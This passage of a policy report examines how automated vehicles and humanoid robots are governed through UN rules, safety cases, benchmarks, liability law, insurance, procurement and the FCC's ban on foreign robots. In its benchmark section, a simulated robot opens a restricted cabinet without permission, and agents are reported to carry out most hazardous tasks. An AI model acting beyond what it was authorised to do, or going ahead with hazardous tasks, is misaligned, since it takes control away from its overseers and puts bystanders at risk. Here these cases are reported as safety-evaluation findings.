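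The United States, China and Canada belong instead to a 1998 agreement, under which they voted for Global Technical Regulation No. 26. According to NHTSA's *Proposal for a New United Nations Global Technical Regulation* (2026), each country that votes for a regulation is expected to begin its own process for adopting some or all of the text, and must explain why in writing if it decides that it can't. The vote therefore commits the United States to considering the rules, but American manufacturers aren't legally required to follow them at home.

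American law also makes the UN rules difficult to adopt. Federal vehicle standards must be objective, and manufacturers certify their own vehicles instead of waiting for approval. The law firm Sidley Austin says in *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* that the United States "almost certainly will not" write the UN text into its regulations. According to GlobalAutoRegs, NHTSA is instead updating its voluntary guidance, which may include chapters on safety cases and safety management, and is taking comments until 31 July 2027. The UN rules will probably remain soft law in the United States, although companies that want to sell in Europe or Japan will have to follow them there.

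Xinhua's *China co-develops first global technical regulation for automated driving systems* (2026) reports that China is preparing compulsory standards that build on the UN text and add more detailed technical requirements.

### Who checks the company's argument

A company that writes its own safety case has an incentive to conclude that its product is safe. In 2006 a British military Nimrod aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan and crashed, killing all 14 people on board. BAE Systems had recently prepared a safety case for the Nimrod, and an independent adviser had approved it. In his official review in 2009, Charles Haddon-Cave called the safety case "a lamentable job from start to finish". BAE had assumed that the aircraft was safe because it had flown for decades, and had missed the fire hazard.

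But the company also knows the machine best, and a written argument gives critics something specific to attack. Haddon-Cave recommended making safety cases shorter and clearer rather than abolishing them. The UN rules also let authorities run their own tests. Draft guidance collected by GlobalAutoRegs would let them choose test situations at or beyond the limits of the conditions the vehicle was designed for. These tests are optional, so an authority short of money or staff might skip them.

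The rules also call for an independent review of the safety case, but the Alliance points out that the draft did not specify whether the reviewer must come from outside the company. It wants employees in a separate department to qualify. Such an internal review might improve the safety case, but it wouldn't count as verification.

Even an honest outside assessor may not understand the technology. The Alliance argues that no country has the technical capacity to assess safety cases in the depth that the UN text envisages, and that the draft did not clearly specify auditors' qualifications. It may well be right about capacity, although its members have an interest in saying so because they would rather certify their own vehicles. People who can find subtle flaws in a driving model can usually earn more by building such models. Authorities have started holding joint workshops to share what they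 learn, which should help. The need for expertise is more urgent because countries accept each other's approvals, so a mistake by the least experienced authority can put an unsafe vehicle on the roads of many countries.

The Alliance also objects that the rules have no measurable pass mark. Nobody has agreed on how often a "competent and careful" driver crashes, and the rules don't specify how many test scenarios are enough. For now, the Alliance would rely on the "absence of unreasonable risk", which is no easier to measure. The draft guidance doesn't help much. One proposal removed a reference to statistical methods for choosing sample sizes, although another encouraged companies to explain how many people they tested.

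A bad safety metric can be worse than none, as California found when companies competed on miles between disengagements. A safety case can still include a metric, but the company has to choose and defend it. In *First UN Global Regulations on Automated Driving Systems Adopted* (2026), the FIA, an international federation of motoring organisations, describes the UN rules as a beginning and operational experience as the true test.

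### What a clean record can prove

Operational experience proves less than people tend to assume. Suppose that a robot's failures happen independently and at a constant average rate of *r* per hour. The probability of seeing no failures in *N* hours is then e^(−*rN*). To find the highest rate that is still reasonably consistent with a clean record, set this probability to 5%:

e^(−*rN*) = 0.05, so *rN* = ln 20 ≈ 3, and *r* ≈ 3/*N*.

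If 500 robots each work 2,000 hours in a year, they accumulate a million hours. If none of them fails, the 95% upper bound on the failure rate is 3 per million hours. The true rate could be much lower, but showing with the same confidence that it is below 1 per million hours would take three million hours without a failure, or three years for this fleet.

| Record | 95% upper bound per million hours |
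|---|---|
| 250,000 hours, no failures | 12 |
| 1 million hours, no failures | 3 |
| 3 million hours, no failures | 1 |
| 3 million hours, 1 failure | 1.6 |

Whether 3 failures per million hours is good depends on what counts as a failure. Private employers in the United States record roughly 12 injuries and illnesses per million hours worked, so fewer than 3 injuries per million robot hours might be respectable. But American workplaces have about one death per 60 million hours worked. The fleet would have to run for 180 years without a death to show that its robots kill people less often than that.

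The calculation also assumes that the maker learns of every failure and that future conditions will resemble past ones. A robot's record over a million hours in a quiet aisle is little evidence that it is safe in a crowded shop.

Companies can learn faster from near misses than from accidents, because near misses are more common. The European Commission presented to the UN group research on a dataset of 1,402 crashes and 5,262 near-crashes. A measure of following distance distinguished crashes from normal driving with a score of 0.883, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. A robot maker could track stumbles and how close the robot comes to people, but it would first have to show that these predict injuries.

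Software updates also weaken the evidence from operating hours. If the maker changes the robots' behaviour every three months, the fleet spends only 250,000 hours on each version, and a clean record for one version gives an upper bound of 12 per million hours. Hours from earlier versions still count to the extent that the maker can show the update didn't affect what was tested. This is fairly easy to show for a force limiter with its own unchanged software. It is much harder for a retrained model, because the robot may pick up boxes differently and lose its balance in new ways, much as a Waymo update introduced the school-bus fault.

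The maker can run the new model on recorded situations, repeat the most important physical tests and update a few robots first. Waiting for a long clean record before every release would delay fixes. The Netherlands has proposed auditing how companies develop and change AI models, instead of having authorities approve each updated model. This would be quicker, but the auditors would need to be good at spotting when a company has tested too little.

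A fleet's failure rate covers more than a performance level does, though the two can look similar because level d also allows up to one dangerous failure per million hours. A performance level describes one safety function, such as the emergency stop, and engineers calculate it largely from the reliability of its parts and how well the system detects faults. The fleet's rate counts harmful events from any cause, including a robot handing a child a knife while its emergency stop works perfectly.

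A clean fleet record also doesn't show that the stop is reliable. If workers pressed it only 100 times in a million hours and it worked every time, the upper bound on its chance of failing when pressed is still about 3%.

### Safety tests for robot models

Makers need other evidence while they accumulate hours, and researchers have begun to test whether robot models recognise danger. Google DeepMind's ASIMOV benchmark, released in 2025, tests whether models can identify undesirable actions in situations based partly on hospital injury reports. In the best result, a model given written rules generated from real-world data agreed with people's judgments 84.3% of the time. This is useful evidence about semantic hazards, such as putting a hot pan on a plastic tablecloth, but it doesn't show that a model that answers correctly in writing will also move the arm safely.

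SafeAgentBench, from 2024, had AI agents plan 750 household tasks in a simulator, many of them hazardous. Even the most cautious agent refused only 10% of the hazardous tasks that the researchers described in detail. Newer models may do much better, so a safety case would need results for the model the robot runs.

A few tests examine what happens when something goes wrong. *EmbodiedGovBench* (Qin, Luan and colleagues, 2026) proposes giving a robot a task and then introducing a problem, such as a failed grasp, a faulty sensor or a software upgrade. The benchmark checks whether the robot recovers safely, whether it detects that an upgrade has broken something, how quickly a person can step in, and whether the logs show who authorised what.

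In one worked example, a simulated kitchen robot has to fetch a mug it can't see, and it needs permission to open a cabinet of fragile items. One system opens the cabinet without permission, finds the mug and finishes the task. Another asks a supervisor, gets approval after 1.2 seconds and also finishes. An ordinary benchmark would give both full marks, but here the first scores 0.58 out of 1 for respecting limits on its actions and the second scores 1. The scores illustrate the method and are not evidence about a robot on sale.

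The overall score averages four groups of measures, and the delay before a person can take over is one of six measures in its group. With the default equal weights, a robot with the worst possible delay could still score about 0.96 if it did everything else perfectly. Qin and colleagues acknowledge that they have not calibrated the weights against real data, and they recommend reporting each part separately. For a robot that might fall on someone, a regulator would do better to set a minimum for each part, so that good record-keeping can't make up for a slow override.

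None of these benchmarks amounts to a safety case, because they don't connect a score to a particular robot, workplace and level of risk. There is no well-known example of a robot maker publishing a complete safety case for a humanoid, although makers may show them privately to customers or testing laboratories. Automated-vehicle companies have been somewhat more open. Aurora, which develops driverless trucks, published the structure of its safety case in 2021, but this outline is of limited use to outsiders without the evidence for its claims.

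As of the end of 2026, robots have no counterpart to the UN rules. The nearest equivalent is the technical file under the EU's Machinery Regulation, which authorities will normally see only if they ask for it.

Approving a driving system separately from the vehicle, an idea from the UN's follow-up work, could also help with robots whose model and body come from different companies. British officials discussed this approach in October 2026 so that an authority would not have to assess the same system again for every vehicle type. They warned that a supplier might withhold information from the vehicle manufacturer and that legal responsibility could become unclear. A robot version would need to specify which evidence the model developer must hand over, and the robot maker would still have to test the model in its own machine.

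## Liability, insurance, procurement and market access

Ignoring a voluntary standard can cost a company money. ISO's specification for collaborative robots, for instance, limits the force on a trapped hand to 140 newtons. If a maker ignores that limit and its robot crushes a cook's fingers, the cook's lawyer can show the jury the limit as evidence of what a careful maker would have done. Even before an injury, an insurer might charge the maker more, or a restaurant chain might refuse to buy the robot. If the maker advertised that the robot met the limit, a consumer regulator could also pursue the company for deception.

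*Soft Law 2.0* (Marchant and Gutierrez, 2023) presents soft law as an agile and effective way to govern AI, and indirect enforcement of this kind is central to the case for it. In 2019, Marchant listed possible enforcers, including insurers, business partners, research funders, journals, courts and the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which polices deceptive business practices in the United States. These bodies already have some power over companies, so this kind of enforcement doesn't require a new statute. If the argument is right, it could make up for soft law's main weakness, which is a lack of enforcement. Most of the 634 AI programmes in the Arizona State University database had no public enforcement mechanism.

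The evidence is much stronger for some of these links than for others. American courts use voluntary standards, but give them less weight than companies might hope. Insurers and buyers have mostly acted on other kinds of information. There is hardly any record of a regulator punishing a company for breaking a technology code.

### Voluntary standards in American courts

*An Initial Assessment of Standards in Technology Tort Litigation* (Hurwitz and Lu, 2026) examined 107 American cases that discussed industry standards. Companies almost never won a case just because they had followed a standard, and they rarely lost one just because they hadn't. Courts treat a standard as evidence and decide for themselves whether the company was careful or the product was defective.

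This approach goes back at least to a 1932 case about two tugboats, one of them the *T.J. Hooper*, that lost their barges in a storm. The tugs had no working radios to receive the weather forecast. Few tug owners supplied radios at the time, but the court held that a whole industry can lag behind what reasonable care requires. A robot maker therefore can't rely on a weak standard just because its competitors follow it.

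Lawyers also argue about whether a standard applies to the case. It may have been published after the maker sold the product, be addressed to employers when the defendant is a manufacturer, or cover a different danger. The 140-newton limit would help the cook whose fingers were crushed, but it doesn't apply to a robot that gently hands a child a steak knife.

The weight courts give industry standards also depends on the type of claim. If a robot has a badly fitted bolt, the court compares it with the maker's own design, so industry standards are largely irrelevant. If the design itself is in question, many courts will consider standards, but in 2023 Pennsylvania's supreme court ruled that a manufacturer can't use compliance with them to defend a product's design under strict liability, where the question is whether the product is defective, not whether the maker was careful.

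The 107 cases are not a representative sample, and they leave out disputes that were settled privately. Hurwitz and Lu also used ChatGPT to look for patterns in the cases and draft the findings, which they then revised. Their survey is more useful for showing which arguments courts accept than for estimating how often each one succeeds.

In August 2025 a Miami jury ordered Tesla to pay about $243 million over a fatal 2019 crash involving its Autopilot system. Such a verdict gives manufacturers a reason to be careful, but it doesn't show that a voluntary standard determined the outcome. No prominent verdict about nanomaterials or drones seems to have depended on a voluntary code either.

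Legislatures can give standards more weight than courts do. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Incentives or Obligations?* describes laws in Colorado, Texas, California, New York and Montana that incorporate voluntary AI standards, in some cases as a defence for companies that follow them. *Private Standards as Liability Shields* recommends this approach to other states. Such a defence would give companies a reason to comply, but it could protect them from claims about dangers the standard doesn't cover. For robots run by foundation models, those dangers would include most semantic hazards.

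### The EU's revised Product Liability Directive

Under the EU's 1985 product liability law, an injured person had to prove that the product was defective and that the defect caused the injury, but not that the manufacturer was careless. It was unclear whether software counted as a product. *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* replaces that law and makes three changes that matter for robots.

Liability without fault now covers software, including software built into another product, as EU Monitor's *Considerations on COM(2022)495* sets out. According to DataGuidance's *EU* (2024), the developer of an AI system counts as a manufacturer. A company that supplies only the model can therefore be liable for harm caused by a robot it did not build.

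Januschewsky (2026), in *Neue Produkthaftung*, explains that a manufacturer can also be liable after the sale for a faulty update or a missing security update, for as long as it controls the software. Under the old law, a manufacturer could usually escape liability by showing that the defect had not existed when it put the product on the market.

The last change makes defects easier to prove. A court can order a company to disclose evidence and present it in an understandable form. The court must presume a defect if the company fails to disclose the evidence, if the product breached a mandatory safety requirement meant to prevent that kind of injury, or if the product obviously malfunctioned in ordinary use. It must also presume a defect, a causal link or both if technical complexity makes them excessively difficult to prove and the claimant shows that they are likely. The company can try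 to rebut any of these presumptions.

The presumption about safety requirements applies only to mandatory ones. Breaching the Machinery Regulation could trigger it, but ignoring a voluntary ISO standard alone would not. The directive therefore reinforces hard law more than soft law, although a court may still consider the ISO standard when deciding how safe the public could expect the robot to be.

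Member states had until 9 December 2026 to write the directive into national law. Reed Smith's *EU Product Liability Directive* (2026) reported late that summer that only Hungary, Croatia and Lithuania had finished. Twelve other countries had drafts, seven had taken first steps, and five had made no known public progress. Germany's new law applies from 9 December (Nicolas, *Neues Produkthaftungsrecht*, 2026), but five days before the deadline Austria's government had not sent a bill to parliament. Where a country is late, an injured person generally can't sue a private company directly under the directive.

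The new rules cover products that companies place on the market after 8 December 2026. If a robot sold in November 2026 injures somebody in 2030, the claim could therefore still fall under the old law.

### Who pays when a home robot burns a visitor

Suppose a family owns a humanoid robot whose maker buys the AI model from another company. In March the supplier retrains the model, and the maker sends it to every robot after only a few tests. The new model is worse at carrying full pans. The maker offers a fix in May, but the family keeps postponing installing it. In June the robot spills boiling water on a visitor. A court values the visitor's injuries at €60,000.

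Under the directive, the visitor could sue the maker, because an update the maker controlled made the robot defective. She could also sue the model supplier if the model was a defective component. If both are liable, she can collect the full €60,000 from either one and leave them to divide the cost. If the robot came from China, its EU importer could be liable as well.

The owner's delay would not reduce what the maker owes the visitor. But if the owner had been burned, a court could reduce the compensation because the owner was careless. The maker might argue that it had supplied the fix and could not force anyone to install it. That argument works best when the complaint is that a robot lacked an update, but here the March update caused the problem.

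The visitor would also have a better chance of proving her claim than under the old law. She could ask for the robot's logs and the results of tests run before the March update. If the maker handed over everything and her experts still couldn't explain the neural network because of its complexity, showing that a defect probably caused the spill might be enough for a court to presume that it did. Reed Smith notes that Finland and Sweden have proposed wording that could make this presumption easier to use, which may conflict with the directive.

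The directive does not cover her claim against the owner, which depends on national negligence law. The European Commission had proposed a separate AI Liability Directive to make negligence easier to prove, but withdrew it in 2025. The resulting gaps came up again in *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?* (Jahangir, 2026), an interview with two supporters of stronger AI rules. *Von der Leyen’s centrist allies clash over AI liability rules* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that EU lawmakers disagree about reviving separate rules. The gap probably matters more in shops and amusement parks than in homes, because a business can hurt a visitor by using a robot without defects in a crowded place.

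In the United States, the outcome would depend on the state. A judge might first have to decide whether the model is a product or a service, since it may run in a data centre and change continually. Hurwitz and Lu discuss a lawsuit against the chatbot company Character.AI over a teenager's death, in which a court let the main claims proceed in 2025. The parties reportedly settled in January 2026, before an appeals court could rule on the product-or-service question.

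American states also differ in how they divide responsibility. Suppose the damages were $60,000 and a jury put 50% of the blame on the maker, 30% on the model supplier and 20% on the owner. In a state where each party pays only its own share, the visitor could collect $30,000 from the maker, $18,000 from the supplier and $12,000 from the owner. If the supplier had gone bankrupt, she would lose the $18,000. Other states would let her collect more from the maker.

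American law has some advantages for her too. She could demand many of the maker's internal documents before trial, hire a lawyer who is paid only if she wins, and perhaps receive punitive damages if the maker recklessly ignored the danger. Courts generally give a company's compliance with standards more weight when deciding on punitive damages than when deciding whether it is liable, which may be the best legal reason for an American robot maker to follow a voluntary standard.

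### What insurers have done

An insurer that pays for a robot's accidents has a direct interest in preventing them. It could require the maker to follow a standard, charge a lower premium if the maker does, or refuse coverage.

Nanotechnology provides some evidence that this happens. Marchant writes that some insurers required nanotechnology companies to have risk-management programmes as a condition of liability coverage. Continental Western, an American insurer, instead began excluding nanotubes and nanotechnology from coverage in 2008. In 2010 Lexington Insurance launched a policy for nanomaterial manufacturers that came with risk-management services. There is no good evidence on how many manufacturers these policies reached or whether they made workers safer. Insurers also had little basis for setting prices, because illnesses from nanomaterials might take decades to appear.

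Drone insurers could at least observe the circumstances of a flight. Verifly, which began selling drone cover by the hour in 2016, set its price partly by location. This pricing discourages flights over crowded places but doesn't enforce a code.

Insurers have better data on automated vehicles. Waymo and the reinsurer Swiss Re compared claims over 25.3 million driverless miles with those of human drivers, and found 88% fewer claims for property damage and 92% fewer for injuries. In January 2026 the American insurer Lemonade announced that it would charge Tesla owners about half as much for miles driven with "Full Self-Driving" on. Swiss Re and Lemonade both relied on driving data, not on whether the manufacturer had followed UL 4600 or published a self-assessment. If insurers can measure accidents directly, they have less need for a voluntary standard.

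Insurers have neither long accident records nor reliable counts of operating hours for humanoids. Several Chinese insurers began selling policies for humanoids in 2025, typically covering damage to the robot and injuries to other people. The policies' safety conditions are not well documented in public, so it is unclear whether insurers require a maker to meet any standard.

American insurers could also decide to avoid the risk. In January 2026 Verisk, which writes standard policy wording for the industry, introduced optional exclusions for harm from generative AI. These might apply to a model that generates robot movements, although the wording was evidently written with text and images in mind. A shop owner's ordinary liability insurance may therefore not cover a humanoid robot. An exclusion might persuade the owner not to use the robot, but it could also leave an injured customer with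 nobody able to pay compensation.

### What buyers ask for

A large customer has more influence than an insurer in one respect, because it can refuse to buy the robot. It can also require things that no standard covers, such as notice before the maker changes the model.

Governments have often recommended using their purchases in this way. In The Regulatory Review's *Procurement as an AI Governance Change Agent*, Gutierrez found 86 statements about procurement in the same database of AI programmes. Governments made 48% of them alone and 40% jointly with other organisations. About two-thirds concerned improving how organisations buy AI, and 17% concerned using procurement to speed up the technology's development. British guidance written with the World Economic Forum advises public bodies to keep testing an AI system over its lifespan, which would be good advice for anyone buying a robot that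 receives updates. Gutierrez's count covers statements about what buyers should do, so it doesn't show how many contracts changed.

Drones are a clearer case of purchasing rules having consequences. The US military keeps a "Blue UAS" list of drones approved for purchase, based mainly on their cybersecurity and where their parts come from. In 2026, being on the list became a way for a drone to be exempt from a general ban on new foreign drones. One buyer's list can therefore become a condition for selling to everyone else, although being on this one is little evidence that a drone is physically safe. There are no equally clear cases for the voluntary codes on nanomaterials or automated vehicles.

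Large buyers of humanoids may already impose strict safety terms, but commercial contracts are usually confidential. GXO, a logistics company, signed a multi-year agreement in 2024 to use Agility's Digit, but the safety terms are not public. Agility says laboratory approval has helped it expand, which suggests that some customers care about outside checks, but this doesn't show whether they would have refused an unapproved robot.

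China's Chimelong amusement parks, which may soon host a large AgiBot fleet, would have strong bargaining power to demand reports of the robots' falls and time under remote control. The parks also share their visitors' interest in safety, since an injury would be bad for business. A shop renting one robot for a weekend has much less bargaining power and may not know what to ask for.

### When a broken promise is deception

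A consumer regulator can sometimes enforce a voluntary promise by treating a false claim about it as deception. The FTC has brought such cases against dozens of companies that falsely claimed to take part in voluntary privacy schemes for transferring personal data from Europe to the United States. These claims were easy to check against the official list of participants. Most of the companies agreed to stop making the claim and paid no fine, since the FTC usually can't impose one for a first offence of this kind.

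There is no well-known case of the FTC punishing a company for breaking a voluntary code on nanotechnology, drones or automated driving, so Marchant's argument remains mostly theoretical for those codes. Vague wording is one obstacle, because it would be hard to prove that a drone company had failed to make a "reasonable effort" to warn people before filming them. A company can also avoid deceiving anyone by withdrawing a promise openly, as DJI did when it replaced its flight blocks with warnings.

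Claims about a product's abilities are easier to challenge. In December 2025 California's DMV adopted a judge's finding that Tesla had marketed its driver-assistance systems deceptively. The DMV threatened to suspend Tesla's licence to sell cars in the state, and Tesla stopped using the name "Autopilot" in its marketing there. Hurwitz and Lu describe a separate class action in which customers argue that Tesla implied a higher level of automation than its cars had. SAE's voluntary automation levels help define that dispute.

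A robot maker could face similar claims if it advertised a humanoid as autonomous while a remote operator did most of the work. It might also be liable for deception if it falsely said it met a standard. But this kind of liability depends on what the company said, so it would not apply when a robot falls on someone if the company had promised nothing about falls.

### The American ban on new foreign robots

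On 28 July 2026 the US Federal Communications Commission (FCC) added foreign-produced mobile robots, with immediate effect, to its Covered List of equipment that it considers a threat to national security. Companies need FCC authorisation to import or sell most electronic devices, and equipment on the list can't get it. A shop still doesn't need a safety regulator's approval to start using a humanoid robot, but the maker must now satisfy a national-security rule for each new model.

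According to Sidley's *FCC Adds All Foreign-Produced Advanced Robotic Devices to the Covered List* (2026), the list covers foreign-produced robots that move over the ground, operate at a distance from a person, weigh more than 4.4 pounds (2 kg) including any dock, and have a sensor, a data connection and controlling software. These include humanoids, robot dogs, delivery robots and many robot vacuum cleaners, but not fixed industrial arms, road vehicles subject to separate rules, drones or medical devices.

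A robot counts as "foreign-produced" unless its maker builds it in the United States and American parts account for more than 65% of the cost of its components. The threshold rises to 75% in 2029. Parts from allied countries don't count toward the American share. If an Ohio factory assembles a humanoid from $20,000 of parts, $12,000 of them American, the share is 60% and the robot counts as foreign-produced.

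Under the ban, companies can still import and sell models authorised earlier, and owners can keep using robots they already have, according to an FCC fact sheet (2026). The listing also does not restrict purchases by the federal government. A maker can ask the Department of War, formerly the Department of Defense, for a conditional approval, but it must apply by 1 January 2028 and describe its plans for American hiring, factories and investment. TechRadar's *The FCC has started to ban gadgets with 'foreign surveillance chips' inside* reports that Intel received a waiver for foreign-made factory robots.

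The government had done much the same with drones seven months earlier. Mondaq's *FCC Adds All Foreign-Made Drones and Critical Components to the Covered List* gives the dates of that decision, and the FCC (2026) lists the current exceptions.

| | Drones | Mobile robots |
|---|---|---|
| Security agencies' decision | 21 December 2025 | 27 July 2026 |
| FCC listing | 22 December 2025 | 28 July 2026 |
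| Parts sold separately | Critical components covered | Not covered |
| Who can approve an exception | Department of War or Department of Homeland Security | Department of War |
| American-made products | Exempt until 1 January 2028 if they meet the parts threshold | Not covered if they meet the parts threshold |
| Other exemptions | Blue UAS list until 1 January 2028, and toy drones | No general exemptions |

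The first exemptions from the drone ban came in January 2026 and were due to expire after a year (Mondaq, *FCC Issues Exemptions, Clarifications for Sweeping Prohibition of Foreign-Made Drones*), but the government later extended them. By late July the FCC had updated the drone entry four times. Pillsbury (2026) mentions a further proposal to stop imports of some "military-grade" drones that the FCC had already authorised. Makers of existing robot models therefore can't be sure that their exemption will last.

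The government could move this fast because Congress had already given it the power. The FCC must list equipment once the security agencies make a determination, and in this case it did so within a day. The Remote ID rule for drones took far longer, but its process gave outsiders a chance to point out mistakes, which the robot listing did not.

The robot listing came about two years after Digit began paid warehouse work and probably two years before ISO will publish its standard for balancing robots. The listing is based on origin rather than safety, so an American humanoid that falls on people can pass the parts test, while a safer German one can fail it. The security agencies did have some evidence of risks to users, including a 2026 software flaw that exposed camera feeds and maps from thousands of household robots. They also warned that someone could take control of a robot remotely,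 which could injure people. But the test doesn't measure how well a maker has protected its robot against attack.

The listing could make some robots harder to repair. FCC rules would have stopped makers from changing foreign robots the agency had already authorised, even to fix a security flaw. On the day of the listing, the FCC waived this restriction for software updates that protect consumers, until at least 1 January 2029. Sidley notes that the waiver does not cover hardware changes. If a foreign maker found that its humanoid needed a stronger brake, it could have trouble selling the improved version in the United States while the old one remained on sale.
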